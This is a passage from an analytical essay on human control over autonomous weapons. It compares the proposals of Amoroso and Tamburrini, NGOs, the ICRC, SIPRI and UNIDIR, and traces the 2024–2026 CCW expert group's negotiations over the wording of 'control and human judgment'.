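The model connects these roles to particular weapons through "if-then" rules. The "if" part describes what the weapon is for (such as attack or defense), where it operates (such as near civilians) and how it works (such as whether it loiters, learns or flies in a swarm). The "then" part names one of five levels of control, which Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt from a scale by the computer scientist Noel Sharkey.

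| Level | Who does what | When the model allows it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Always |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses one | Always |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack | Planned attacks on known targets; attacks on people or crewed vehicles where there are no civilians, as in some deserts or on the high seas |
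| 4 | A program selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can stop it | Purely defensive systems that fire at objects such as incoming rockets |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks targets with no human involvement after activation | Never, unless the limits on area and time are so tight that every choice of target is traceable to a person |

Levels 1 and 2 are the default. An army may use a lower level of human control only if states have agreed internationally on an exception for that type of weapon and use. The 2021 article gives one such exception. If a weapon's only function is to defend against objects, and the army deploys it in a sufficiently structured setting, human operators must supervise its selection of targets and be able to override it.

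A Phalanx gun on a warship far out at sea meets the first condition because it is designed to shoot down missiles heading for the ship. It meets the second because there are no airliners or fishing boats nearby that it could mistake for a missile. The rule therefore requires level 4, where a sailor watches the system and can stop it. At level 3, the sailor would have to approve each target, and the missile might hit the ship before the sailor could do so.

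Suppose the ship enters a harbour beneath the approach path of a busy airport. The gun and the sailor are the same, but the setting is no longer structured, so the exception no longer applies. The crew must again choose every target themselves, which probably means switching off automatic mode and accepting some risk to the ship. If a navy finds that risk too high, it has to persuade other states to agree to another exception.

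The rule's first condition is weak because it is based on what the army has programmed a weapon to hit, and the weapon can misidentify its target. The Patriot battery that misclassified the British Tornado was also defending against missiles. After such an error, operators can prevent the attack only if they notice the mistake in time. Amoroso and Tamburrini acknowledge that people trust a machine too readily when all they can do is override it. They want operators to be trained in how the weapon fails and to have displays that show which data it used and why it proposes a target.

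Their treatment of level 5 is stricter than it looks. They would allow a salvo of missiles to divide up a particular line of tanks, because a person chose those tanks. But they would not allow the British Brimstone missile to search a box on the map for vehicles, although they call it a borderline case. An early Brimstone that worked only in this way was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and in 2007 the Royal Air Force urgently requested a version that let a person mark the target with a laser. The SMArt 155 shell would probably also fail under their model, which would therefore permit the Phalanx but rule out some weapons that armies already have.

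The restrictive default is the main difference from the ICRC's otherwise similar proposal, which permits, within limits, whatever it does not ban. The default puts the burden on the state that wants a new weapon. But under a consensus rule, any government could veto an exception, including one that would protect a rival's ships. Amoroso and Tamburrini still prefer this default to leaving the matter to national policy. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons already draws similar distinctions between defending a base and selecting humans as targets, but it lets senior officials override those distinctions.

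### What campaigners want in a treaty

The main coalition of NGOs, Stop Killer Robots, has more than 300 member organisations, including Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International. In 2019 it asked for a ban on weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control, in the *Statement on Options for Future Work* that Human Rights Watch delivered on its behalf. It now wants two bans, and rules for all autonomous weapons that the bans don't cover.

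Stop Killer Robots' *Our policies* says the first ban would cover, for example, a weapon whose user can't limit where or for how long it operates, or one that could change its own type of target during a mission without human approval. The second ban would cover autonomous weapons that target people, even when a human has control over them, so the campaigners no longer consider meaningful human control enough to make every weapon acceptable.

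This second ban conflicts with the working paper less than it seems to. Under the model, a sentry gun in an empty desert could select a human target if a soldier approves each shot. But the coalition counts a weapon as autonomous only if it can apply force without such approval, so this gun apparently falls outside the ban. South Korea's SGR-A1, a robotic sentry at the border with North Korea, can reportedly also fire by itself, though apparently nobody had activated that mode when Amoroso and Tamburrini wrote in 2019. Both proposals would forbid it in that mode.

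For the remaining weapons, Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with a Harvard Law School clinic, calls for three kinds of rules. They cover the operator's understanding of the weapon, the weapon's technology (such as its reliability), and its use, with limits on area, time and type of target. The treaty would also include a general duty to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force, to close unforeseen loopholes. Amnesty International would extend the bans to cover trade in the prohibited weapons.

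Human Rights Watch said in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (January 2026) that it could accept "context-appropriate human judgment and control", because the description matters more than the term. It was more concerned about the deletion of a passage requiring a weapon's effects to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. That requirement closely resembles Roff and Moyes's first element.

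NGOs have also been willing to wait for the second ban, on weapons that target people. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) criticizes the expert group's draft for not addressing these weapons. But it and Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) both urge states to adopt the draft as a basis for negotiation and add the ban later. This tactic is sensible if negotiations follow, but if they don't, governments will have a text that lacks what the campaigners consider most important.

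Four days before the CCW conference in November 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots jointly asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. States instead gave the expert group two years and left the legal status open, an outcome that Stop Killer Robots called "watered-down", according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The coalition had already pointed out a way around the consensus rule. Under Article 8 of the convention, a state can propose a protocol in writing, and if a majority of the parties agree, a negotiating conference must follow. The coalition argues that willing states should go ahead even if the main arms producers object, though the resulting treaty might not bind the armies most likely to use the weapons.

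### The people in front of the sensor

NGOs also ask who is most likely to suffer from a weapon's mistakes. Human Rights Watch cites a study of three commercial systems that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. Their error rates were at most 0.8 per cent for light-skinned men, but for darker-skinned women they were more than 20 per cent in one system and more than 34 per cent in the other two. A weapon trained on military records, in which most fighters are men, may instead be biased against men and treat young men as fighters.

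This evidence is indirect because it comes from civilian software with a different task, and an army could train its own system on better data. But it suggests a criterion that the military accounts lack. A weapons review should report error rates separately for women, men and people with different skin colours, as well as the average, because the average can be low even when the rate for one group is much higher. It should do the same for people with disabilities, whom Human Rights Watch also considers at heightened risk.

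Human rights groups also consider the use of autonomous weapons outside war. Amnesty International's *Autonomous Weapons Systems in Law Enforcement* (2024) points out that police use force almost exclusively against people, so a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would keep such weapons out of policing altogether. It adds that a machine following fixed instructions can't keep reassessing whether force is still necessary, as a police officer must, while one that adapts to small changes in a person's behaviour becomes unpredictable and so escapes human control. Some machines, such as thermostats, adapt predictably, but Amnesty's claim is plausible for a machine that has to judge whether a frightened man is about to attack.

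### Dignity against fewer deaths

The case for banning weapons that target people rests largely on human dignity. Human Rights Watch argues that every person has inherent worth, and that whoever takes a life must be able to understand that worth and what its loss means. A machine can't understand this because it does not live or suffer, and it treats a person as a set of measurements that fit a profile. A machine that kills therefore wrongs its victim, even an enemy soldier whom another soldier could lawfully have shot. Because the wrong lies in how the decision is made, the argument holds even for a machine that never makes an error, although Human Rights Watch thinks such a machine extremely unlikely.

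People in a war zone may care more about surviving than about how an army makes its decisions. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, the roboticist Ronald Arkin suggested early in the debate that machines might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they could aim more precisely, hold their fire for longer and act without fear or anger. Arkin did not take success for granted and spoke of "daunting problems". But if the machines worked, they might kill six civilians by mistake while taking a town where soldiers would kill ten. The dignity argument implies that the army should still send the soldiers, even though four more civilians would die.

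Burri raises a different objection, that a robot following its algorithm is no more disrespectful than a lion hunting its prey. The comparison is weak because nobody sends the lion, whereas somebody sends the weapon. If someone released a lion into a crowd, we would certainly accuse that person of disrespect for human life. But this also creates a difficulty for the campaigners, because the person who sends the weapon can understand the value of a life.

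The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that the person who sends the weapon decides to use it, but in a fundamental sense nobody decides whether this particular target should live or die. That is true of a weapon that searches a whole district for armed men, but less so of one that an officer activates for two minutes against a single guard post. It is also partly true of ordinary artillery, because gunners firing at a distant position don't consider each person there either. Sparrow's argument therefore supports tight limits on area and time more clearly than a complete ban.

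Campaigners have several replies to the argument from fewer deaths. Human Rights Watch accepts that soldiers and police officers commit terrible abuses, but says that people can also respect the rights of others and face the consequences when they don't. This is true, but it does not help the four civilians. Others refuse to settle the question by counting deaths. *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), a post on the ICRC's blog, calls the matter a moral line and says that talk of "acceptable risk" can obscure what is being decided.

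A better reply is that an army usually doesn't have to choose between soldiers and machines. Amoroso and Tamburrini note that people and machines make different kinds of mistakes. An army could use the machine's precision and still have a person approve each target, and the two together might kill fewer civilians than either alone. This answers the objection about civilian deaths without sacrificing dignity. It fails only where there is no time for approval, and the clearest examples are systems like the Phalanx, which fire at incoming missiles rather than people.

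Nobody has yet shown that weapons acting alone would save many civilians in battles where a human check would lose that advantage. Until somebody does, an army gives up little by keeping a person in the decision, and the possibility of such weapons is not a strong reason to reject the ban. If some weapons do turn out to have this advantage, campaigners will have to say how many deaths they would accept to uphold the principle, and they can't get that number from dignity alone.

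The ban is also narrower than the argument for it. Amnesty International defines the forbidden weapons as those that are triggered by the presence of humans or that use human characteristics as a target profile. A weapon that uses the shape of a supply truck as its target profile is outside this definition, although it will kill the driver, whose life nobody will have considered any more than that of a soldier on foot. The working paper is more consistent because it requires human approval for attacks on crewed vehicles as well as on people. The campaigners' definition is easier to check, since an inspector only needs to read the target profile, but only the general rules on human control would protect the driver.

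## What do the ICRC and UNIDIR contribute?

The ICRC tries to change the law, while UNIDIR tries to help states understand their options and each other. The ICRC wants the same ban on autonomous weapons that target people as the campaigners do, but it argues for the ban mainly from the law of armed conflict. UNIDIR takes no position on the ban. People often name the two bodies together because both work in Geneva and publish studies of autonomous weapons, and neither has a vote when states adopt a text.

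### An advocate and a convenor

The ICRC calls itself neutral because it does not take sides in a war, but it does take positions on the rules. In a paper that it labels as advocacy, the ICRC (2026) calls new binding rules urgent. It also says that the aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons, and that clear rules would spare developers costly redesigns. These arguments are addressed to people who build and use weapons. The ICRC needs armies to listen to it in every war, so it has good reason to argue in terms that a military lawyer can check. Its 2026 position paper concentrates on humanitarian law and sets aside ethics, accountability and policing.

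This restraint probably makes the ICRC's legal analysis easier for governments to use. But a government can respect that analysis and still refuse the treaty the ICRC wants. Russia, the United States and Israel were the main opponents of a binding result in November 2026, according to *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026), a report in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color.

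UNIDIR is an autonomous institute within the United Nations and depends on voluntary contributions. It can compare options and report what states think, but if it endorsed the ban, governments that oppose the ban would have less reason to attend its workshops, so its researchers are careful about what they claim. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), UNIDIR's main recent work on the subject, neither recommends autonomous weapons nor draws legal conclusions about them.

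Nine governments and Microsoft supported that work, but none of the three main opponents of a binding result did, which might lead some diplomats to question its neutrality. Nobody seems to have asked delegations which of the two bodies they trust, so any claim about trust has to rely on indirect signs like these.

### The critical functions

At the first expert talks in May 2014, the ICRC called for human control over the "critical functions" of weapons. As UNIDIR recorded that year, the ICRC meant acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. The ICRC has since reduced the list to selecting a target and applying force to it.

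Nothing else a machine does by itself counts under this test. A boat that steers itself around rocks is not an autonomous weapon, and neither is a missile that locks on to a ship an officer has chosen. A landmine is one, even without a computer, because a passing vehicle or person sets it off and nobody chooses which. In each case the ICRC looks at whether the user knows what the weapon will strike, when and where. The test applies equally to an old mine and to a drone with a neural network, so new technology won't make it obsolete.

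States describe the functions slightly differently, as identifying, selecting and engaging a target. A mine that reacts to weight selects its victim in the ICRC's sense, but arguably doesn't identify anything. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC nevertheless accepted this wording, calling the description in that summer's draft workable and asking states not to weaken it.

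A more serious gap concerns software that only recommends targets, which the ICRC treats as a separate subject. Knowing who performs the critical functions doesn't show whether an officer who approves thirty recommendations an hour has time to think about any of them.

### The study with SIPRI

The ICRC's most detailed work on what control requires in practice is a joint project with SIPRI. In June 2019 the two organisations held a two-day workshop in Stockholm with 29 named speakers and participants. They included Richard Moyes of Article 36 and Merel Ekelhof, who disagree about how much control an army can exercise through planning. The participants discussed fictional but realistic uses of autonomous weapons on land, at sea, under water and in the air. The organisers varied the details, such as whether civilians might be present, what the sensors could detect and how far the weapon relied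 on machine learning.

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and two colleagues, 2020) combines the discussions with further research to examine human control from legal, ethical and operational perspectives.

The legal analysis starts from the familiar problem that the law requires judgements about value and changing circumstances, while a weapon has only measurements and its user doesn't know what it will hit. Some experts thought that a sufficiently sophisticated weapon would need less human control during an attack, while others thought the law requires human judgement however good the machine becomes. Both groups accepted that today's users need some control over the weapon's settings, surroundings and operation, so people may agree on what an army should do even if they disagree about why human control matters.

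The researchers separate two ethical concerns, one about results, such as the risk to civilians, and the other about whether a human thought about each use of force. A strict version of the second would rule out nearly all autonomous weapons, except perhaps those that shoot at missiles or drones with nobody on board. Boulanin and colleagues also point out that a soldier can show mercy to an enemy whom the law allows them to kill. An army could program a weapon to hold its fire when it detects a white flag, but not to choose to show mercy.

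Armies have their own operational reasons to want control, because a weapon that assesses a situation wrongly can kill friendly troops or work against the commander's plan. But human supervision is unreliable, because people trust machines too readily and may also ignore a system that has given false alarms. The commander of the American Patriot batteries in Iraq described the difficulty of staying alert as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

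One remedy is to have more people watching. The researchers cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people a robotic system needs:

$$N_h = N_v + N_p + 1$$

Here $N_h$ is the number of humans, $N_v$ the number of vehicles and $N_p$ the number of payloads they carry, such as cameras or weapons. The extra person is a safety officer. Two drones with one payload each would need five people, and a hundred such drones would need 201. The formula draws on experience with robots in general, so it is at best a rule of thumb for weapons. Still, it suggests that an army can't use a swarm to save personnel and also claim to supervise every drone in it.

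Boulanin and colleagues don't report how many of the experts they consulted held each view, or which scenarios divided the experts most, and the conclusions are the four researchers' own. The study is therefore better evidence of which arguments experts find important than of how many experts accept them.

### Three kinds of limit, and how one can offset another

The practical result is a set of measures that an army can combine:

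| What the army controls | Examples of measures | Why they may not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon and its targets | A narrow target profile, a small search area, a short active time, automatic shutdown outside these limits | Civilians may use similar objects, and a lawful target may become protected |
| The environment | Exclusion zones at sea and in the air, fences and warnings on land, use only where there are no civilians | It is hard to keep civilians out of places where they live and work |
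| The interaction between people and the machine | A live view of the target area, the power to veto or cancel an attack, training | An enemy may jam the link, or events may move too fast for a person |

Boulanin and colleagues expect armed forces to need all three kinds of measure in most situations, but the balance between them can vary. They give the example of a ship defending itself against a large number of missiles.

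Suppose a slow drone approaches a warship. A sailor has time to study the radar track, look at the camera picture and stop the ship's automatic gun if the drone turns out to be civilian. Now suppose twenty missiles will arrive within a minute. The sailor can still switch the gun off, but can't assess each target. The captain could restrict the gun to objects that fly towards the ship at the speed of a missile and activate its automatic mode only for that minute. The navy could also have declared an exclusion zone beforehand and warned civilian aircraft by radio to stay out of it. These tighter limits on targets, time and surroundings make up for the much weaker supervision.

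The study gives no way to calculate how much of one measure makes up for less of another, and nobody can say how many kilometres of exclusion zone are worth one second of a sailor's attention. The captain must still be reasonably certain what the gun will do and have real influence over the attack. This approach is more useful than a bare demand for "sufficient" control because an inspector can list the measures and see what is missing, though two inspectors might still disagree about whether the measures together are enough.

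The researchers also consider some trade-offs unacceptable. If a weapon targets people, they doubt that limits on the weapon and its surroundings could ever be enough, since a soldier may surrender at any moment. Either a supervisor must be able to intervene or a person must make each decision to fire. The researchers also hold that decisions made earlier in the chain of command cannot replace control at the point of use, and here they disagree with accounts that give planning more weight.

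The SIPRI and ICRC study also warns that if an operator merely rubber-stamps a computer's choice of target, the weapon may be an autonomous one "masquerading" as remote-controlled. Sari's test would miss this, because under it a single human decision is enough to keep targeting software from counting as a weapon. The study is more demanding on this point and, for judging control, more convincing.

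### What the ICRC wants now

Boulanin and colleagues left open whether the limits should become treaty rules, standards or best practices. The ICRC soon chose a treaty, and it has recommended binding rules since taking a formal position that emphasised how difficult it is to anticipate and limit the effects of autonomous weapons (ICRC, 2021). The *Statement by ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric* (2024), made to a conference in Vienna, called for governments to negotiate a treaty by 2026.

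The ICRC now proposes a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to target people directly. Armies could use the remaining autonomous weapons only against targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, and only where there are no civilians. The treaty would also limit how long, over what area and on what scale a weapon may operate, and would require effective supervision by people who can intervene in time.

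This position uses all three kinds of limit from the 2020 study but leaves less room to loosen one in exchange for tightening another. Under the study's approach, an army might try to compensate for nearby civilians by watching the weapon more closely, whereas the ICRC's proposed treaty would forbid using the weapon there at all. Fixed rules are easier to check, but they will sometimes forbid an attack that careful supervision would have made lawful.

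The case for banning weapons that target people depends heavily on the difficulty of recognising surrender. A soldier who puts down a rifle and raises both hands may look to a sensor much like one who is about to shoot. Even governments disagree about some signals, such as the white flag, which France and Belgium treat as a sign of surrender and the United States and Canada treat as a request to talk. A swarm of machines that could not recognise surrender or serious wounds might keep firing until nobody was left alive. The ICRC says this could break the rule against fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

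Civilians raise similar problems, because whether they can lawfully be attacked may depend on motives that a camera would not show. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base to help the enemy may be a lawful target during the theft, but one who does so to sell them remains protected from attack.

The ICRC's proposal would limit targets to those that are military by nature. A weapon could not search for civilian trucks that an army has temporarily borrowed, which may look the same as trucks driven by fleeing families. This partly fills a gap in the campaigners' ban, which would allow a weapon to search for supply trucks and kill their drivers, but a weapon could still attack a tank with its crew inside.

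The expert group's draft of summer 2026 contained neither of these rules, so the ICRC wrote a provision for each. It wanted the ban to cover any weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". But like the campaigners, it preferred an incomplete text to none, and it called the existing draft a strong and sufficient basis for negotiations.

A sceptical government could object that the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people goes further than its argument supports. The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage" a realistic battle in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks. That is a judgement about battlefields, and there may be exceptions, such as a fenced strip of border that nobody has any reason to enter. Existing law might permit the weapon there, but the ban would still apply.

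The ICRC bases its answer partly on the history of anti-personnel mines. States first tried to make these acceptable with restrictions and precautions, but civilians kept dying, so in 1997 many states agreed to ban them completely. The comparison is a good reply to the example of the fence, since armies fenced and marked minefields too. It is weaker for weapons that are active only briefly, because a mine can stay active for years while a loitering munition soon runs out of fuel. The ICRC also warns that once such weapons exist, armed groups may acquire them and police forces may use them.

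The ICRC wants states to act before that happens, as they did when they banned blinding lasers. An early ban is easier because armies mostly use autonomous weapons against objects. In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president warned that the world was close to letting machines target humans, which they called a moral red line. Al-Monitor (2026) reported this appeal and added that, according to experts, nobody had yet confirmed a case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting people. The ICRC also repeated its warning that armies are using autonomous weapons in a wider range of environments.

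In November 2026, the ICRC regretted that states had missed the chance to agree on a binding treaty and gave a newer reason for urgency. According to ABC Color, it said artificial intelligence systems were showing that they could act beyond the control of the people who develop, test or use them. This strengthens the case for the ban on unpredictable weapons but adds little to the case against mines or sensor-fused shells like the SMArt 155, which can hit the wrong vehicle without artificial intelligence.

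### UNIDIR's questions about the phrase

UNIDIR started with the term "meaningful human control" itself. In May 2014 it held a meeting on the term, whose participants included Moyes, Sparrow and the ICRC's Neil Davison, who later co-wrote the study with SIPRI. The UNIDIR paper that followed examined how far the term could help the negotiations.

UNIDIR thought the main strength of meaningful human control as a concept was that diplomats could discuss it without needing technical knowledge or predicting what engineers would invent. It also left room for ethical concerns that a purely legal or technical debate would push aside.

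However, "meaningful" is subjective. One person may think control is meaningful if an operator has time to stop the attack, while another may accept a reliable design with no operator. UNIDIR also asked how anyone could keep control when an enemy jams the radio link, or when two equally advanced armies fight too fast for people to follow. A strict definition might even rule out weapons that nobody had complained about. The defence analyst Paul Scharre had already noted that many existing weapons would fail one of the standards proposed that May.

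UNIDIR compared the phrase "meaningful human control" with two alternatives. The first was to require that a weapon comply predictably with humanitarian law, which engineers can test, at least in theory. But states would have to decide how many errors to accept, and the software would need measurable substitutes for legal judgements. A crude program might, for instance, classify every male between 15 and 45 as a fighter. The second was to require that a human intend each lethal attack. That would express what many people find wrong with killing by machine, but it is unclear whether the intention should be the designer's, the commander's or someone else's. UNIDIR concluded that the broader phrase already included both ideas.

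The paper also listed eight things that affect control: how the weapon functions, where it operates, for how long, how predictable it is, whether it attacks objects or people, whether it moves, how fully it must comply with the law, and how outsiders could verify any of this. Several reappear in the 2020 study as practical measures. UNIDIR mostly left them as questions, and some of its doubts still apply. For example, a thirty-minute time limit achieves little if the operator can restart the weapon every thirty minutes without checking anything.

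### Decisions below the waterline

In 2020 UNIDIR shifted its focus from the phrase "meaningful human control" to the people who make military decisions. *The Human Element In Decisions About The Use Of Force* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020) presents a framework as a large diagram of an iceberg. The use of a weapon is the visible tip, and the decisions that lead to it are under water, with those of political leaders at the bottom. The diagram explains the military significance of each decision and the law that applies to it. The framework develops Ekelhof's argument that much of the control over an attack comes before anybody fires.

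Above the political leaders are three levels of command. Suppose that a government decides to stop air raids on its capital:

- At the strategic level, commanders turn this political aim into a military objective, such as weakening the enemy's air force.
- At the operational level, they turn the objective into tasks. One task might be to destroy the radars in a certain valley within two nights, so that aircraft can pass through it.
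- At the tactical level, a commander directs the forces that carry out the task, and might choose between a crewed aircraft and a loitering munition that searches the valley by itself.

If the munition then hits a civilian radar, an investigator can use the framework to look beyond the tactical commander. The search area may have been too large, but the operational order may also have allowed too little time for anyone to survey the valley first. Each level restricts the choices of the next, so a mistake near the bottom of the iceberg can leave the commander at the top with only bad options.

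The diagram covers planned attacks and faster ones against targets that appear late. It leaves out self-defence and direct contact between enemy forces, in which targets emerge during the operation. That is a large omission, because many of the autonomous weapons that armed forces already have, such as the Phalanx, are for defence against sudden attack. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli also don't say how much human judgement each level needs. Their framework helps states locate control, but two governments that disagree about whether a person should approve every target could both use it.

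### From a phrase to scenarios

In its 2025 and 2026 work, UNIDIR deals with this problem by asking states about particular situations. It published two studies in 2025: a review of the legal literature by Netta Goussac and Magdalena Pacholska, and a report by Yasmin Afina on consultations in several regions. As Persi Paoli and colleagues summarise them, many disagreements about autonomous weapons are older disagreements about humanitarian law that the weapons make worse. A good example is probably how to weigh the military advantage of an attack "as a whole". States were not ready to agree on one interpretation, but they were interested in concrete measures for complying with the law. The studies also found that working through scenarios was a good way to identify such measures.

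UNIDIR therefore produced the compendium, a catalogue of fictional military scenarios. UNIDIR's *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* (2026) presents it as a reference tool for states still developing their policies. Some scenarios are set in a war between two invented states, Alpha and Beta, and others in a conflict between Alpha and an armed group. Each one describes the events, the mission and its targets, and several ways an army could use an autonomous weapon. The researchers deliberately don't rank these options or say which are lawful.

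The users then change the conditions. In a mission against supply vehicles, for instance, the road might be empty, full of refugees, or unobserved for so long that nobody knows who is on it. Each country adds its own weapons, doctrine and rules of engagement, and discusses how much control people need over identifying, selecting and engaging the target. A country can also use the mission to work out technical requirements, such as how accurate the sensors must be or whether the operator needs a way to override the weapon.

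This is a clear advance on 2014, because delegates can support "meaningful human control" without deciding anything, but they find it harder to avoid a decision about a specific case, such as refugees on a road.

UNIDIR's terms have also changed, and not only for the better. In 2014 UNIDIR considered "control" more precise than the ambiguous "in the loop" and less passive than "judgment". In 2026 its researchers suggested the categories "in", "on" and "out of the loop" as a common approach. They presented judgement as the wider idea because it includes decisions about design and planning, while many people take "control" to mean operating the weapon directly. Their note on terminology doesn't mention "meaningful". These choices follow the language of the negotiations, where states had moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

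The compendium's focus is also narrower. Its legal questions are all about humanitarian law, though the researchers say other branches of law may also matter. In 2014 UNIDIR warned that a test based only on humanitarian law would push ethics aside. A group could complete an exercise without discussing whether a machine should kill a soldier whom it may lawfully kill.

Agreement between UNIDIR and the ICRC is also weaker confirmation than it might seem, because some of the same people have worked with both. Goussac, who co-wrote UNIDIR's 2025 literature review and gave legal advice on the compendium, had earlier worked for the ICRC and co-written its study with SIPRI. The law professor Rain Liivoja attended the Stockholm workshop that led to that study, reviewed the study and later advised on the compendium. Such overlap is normal in a small field, and it helps explain why the two bodies describe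 the problem in similar ways.

### Does neutral language hide disagreement?

Persi Paoli and colleagues write that the various terms for human control refer to "the same basic principle", the importance of people in decisions about the use of force. They are right at that level of generality, but a critic could reply that a convenor who speaks so generally hides the dispute. Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of control and Austria wants common legal rules, yet both could accept that statement. Diplomats might agree on such wording and believe they had made progress, even though it committed nobody to anything.

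The usual defence of a neutral exercise is that some governments would not take part in a discussion that assumed the need for a ban. Many others have no national position yet, and a neutral exercise lets them study the question before taking one. States can also use a fictional war to compare their interpretations of the law without revealing what their own weapons can do.

This defence's claim about reluctant governments is plausible but hard to test. The main opponents of a binding treaty attend the CCW talks, but they would have a reason to attend whatever words UNIDIR used, because the consensus rule lets any state present block a text. The argument is stronger for UNIDIR's voluntary workshops, where a government loses nothing by staying away.

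Questions that seem neutral can also contain assumptions. One question in the compendium is whether an autonomous weapon would comply with the law at least as reliably as a non-autonomous one used for the same purpose. This is the natural test for many commanders, but anyone who thinks a machine should never decide to kill a person will reject the comparison, even if the machine makes fewer mistakes.

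Neutral wording is therefore more useful at the start of a discussion than at the end. It can get a campaigner and a general to join the same exercise, where each must say whether a human has to approve the strike on the road with the refugees. If UNIDIR then reported only that everyone supported "context-appropriate" judgement, it would hide the most useful result. It could instead publish how many participants required human approval, under which conditions and why, without naming any government or saying who was right.

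## What have governments accepted, and what have they removed?

Only governments can turn a definition into law. The words their diplomats agree on in the Group of Governmental Experts may one day bind their own armed forces, whereas working through one of UNIDIR's fictional wars commits them to nothing. Governments also know what their forces can carry out. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript from the group's last week of talks, contains many examples of governments drawing on that knowledge. Singapore, for instance, objected to a clause requiring people to be able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation, because a crew defending against a missile may have only seconds. Since the group works by consensus, one such objection can be enough to change the text.

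### The American, British and Dutch wordings

The United States uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force in Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. The directive also requires realistic testing and a legal review. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), a commentary by Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, the appropriate level depends on the weapon, the mission and the function within the weapon. A system defending troops against drones may need less human input during the fight than a loitering munition in a city. The phrase therefore permits almost any weapon in some setting, as long as commanders and operators still exercise some judgment.

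Mako and Al-Thani doubt that such a flexible standard will hold in a long war. They describe Israeli operators in Gaza who spent about twenty seconds on each target that the Lavender software proposed. They acknowledge that Lavender only recommends targets and that American rules differ from Israeli ones. But the example suggests that human judgement can become a formality without any change in official policy.

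British diplomats have spoken of "context-appropriate human involvement", according to another delegation in a United Nations transcript. In September 2026 they explained that a person must make the judgements the law requires, such as whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, and that "measures of control" then put those judgements into effect. Not all of these measures have to be human. For instance, a commander might decide that a weapon must stay on one side of a river and let software enforce the boundary. The British approach permits a weapon that nobody supervises in flight if somebody judged its likely effects beforehand and set suitable limits.

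The Dutch idea of a "wider loop" also counts decisions made during planning as part of human control. It keeps the stronger word "control" but allows staff at headquarters to exercise much of that control hours before an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini criticised the idea as too permissive.

Suppose an army wants to send a Harpy to search for radars for nine hours over an area with a civilian airport. The American phrase allows this if the responsible commander considers the level of judgement appropriate. The British approach also requires someone to assess the likely effects and choose measures to match, perhaps a smaller search area. Under the Dutch approach, an investigator would ask whether planners had approved the area and the type of target. None of the three sets a maximum number of hours. The British wording is probably the most useful to an investigator, because it requires an assessment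 and measures based on it, both of which can leave a record.

### An argument about word order

The Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) spent 30 days in formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 on a text that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. The *Rolling text* (2025), as it stood in December, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to keep the use and effects of autonomous weapons lawful, and listed five measures by which states "should" ensure it. Belgium later told the group that "human judgment and control" was already a compromise, since many delegations had started from meaningful human control.

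The United States would not accept even the compromise. According to the Lieber Institute, its delegation refused the term "human control" in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Pakistan's delegate later objected that "care" describes how someone behaves, whereas control requires the ability to act. For example, an officer might launch a weapon carefully but have no control over it afterwards because nobody can recall it.

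In the last week the chair proposed "control and human judgment" instead, which separates "human" from "control". Israel welcomed the change because the old phrase could suggest that people must control a weapon continuously. Pakistan warned that readers of the new phrase might think a machine could control itself. It pointed out that only people could set the search area, the duration and the target profile.

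China also preferred the provision's earlier order and wanted human control to be its core. But it asked the group to delete the references to limits on how long and over what area a weapon could operate, which it found too restrictive.

The next sentence of the chair's proposal caused more difficulty. It allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the attack's expected effects that it would be lawful. Norway feared that this wording made a judgement before activation sufficient in every case, although the law also requires constant care and so may require a new judgement when circumstances change. Israel worried instead that the sentence might require a human determination each time an army used the weapon.

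Ireland proposed adding that people must remain able to put their judgement into effect throughout the operation. Singapore objected to this clause, and Finland added that every weapon reaches a point after which nobody can abort the attack. Norway replied that the clause did not require constant control. It meant that if the law calls for a judgement at some moment, people must be able to apply that judgement to the weapon at that moment.

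Norway's reading answers much of Singapore's objection. A ship's crew might make its main judgement when it switches on the automatic mode, and the law can hardly require another in the last three seconds. If a Harpy is in the air for nine hours, though, an enemy may move the radar next to a hospital, and the army would then need a way to call the weapon back. Norway's reading works only if states agree on when the law requires a new judgement, and lawyers still dispute that.

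### What the adopted words mean

The group adopted its report by consensus on the night of 4 September. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised it at a preparatory meeting a week later, according to another United Nations transcript. The report keeps the chair's word order in requiring "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". It also describes how people exercise that control, and Italy confirmed at the preparatory meeting that they may do so "directly or indirectly".

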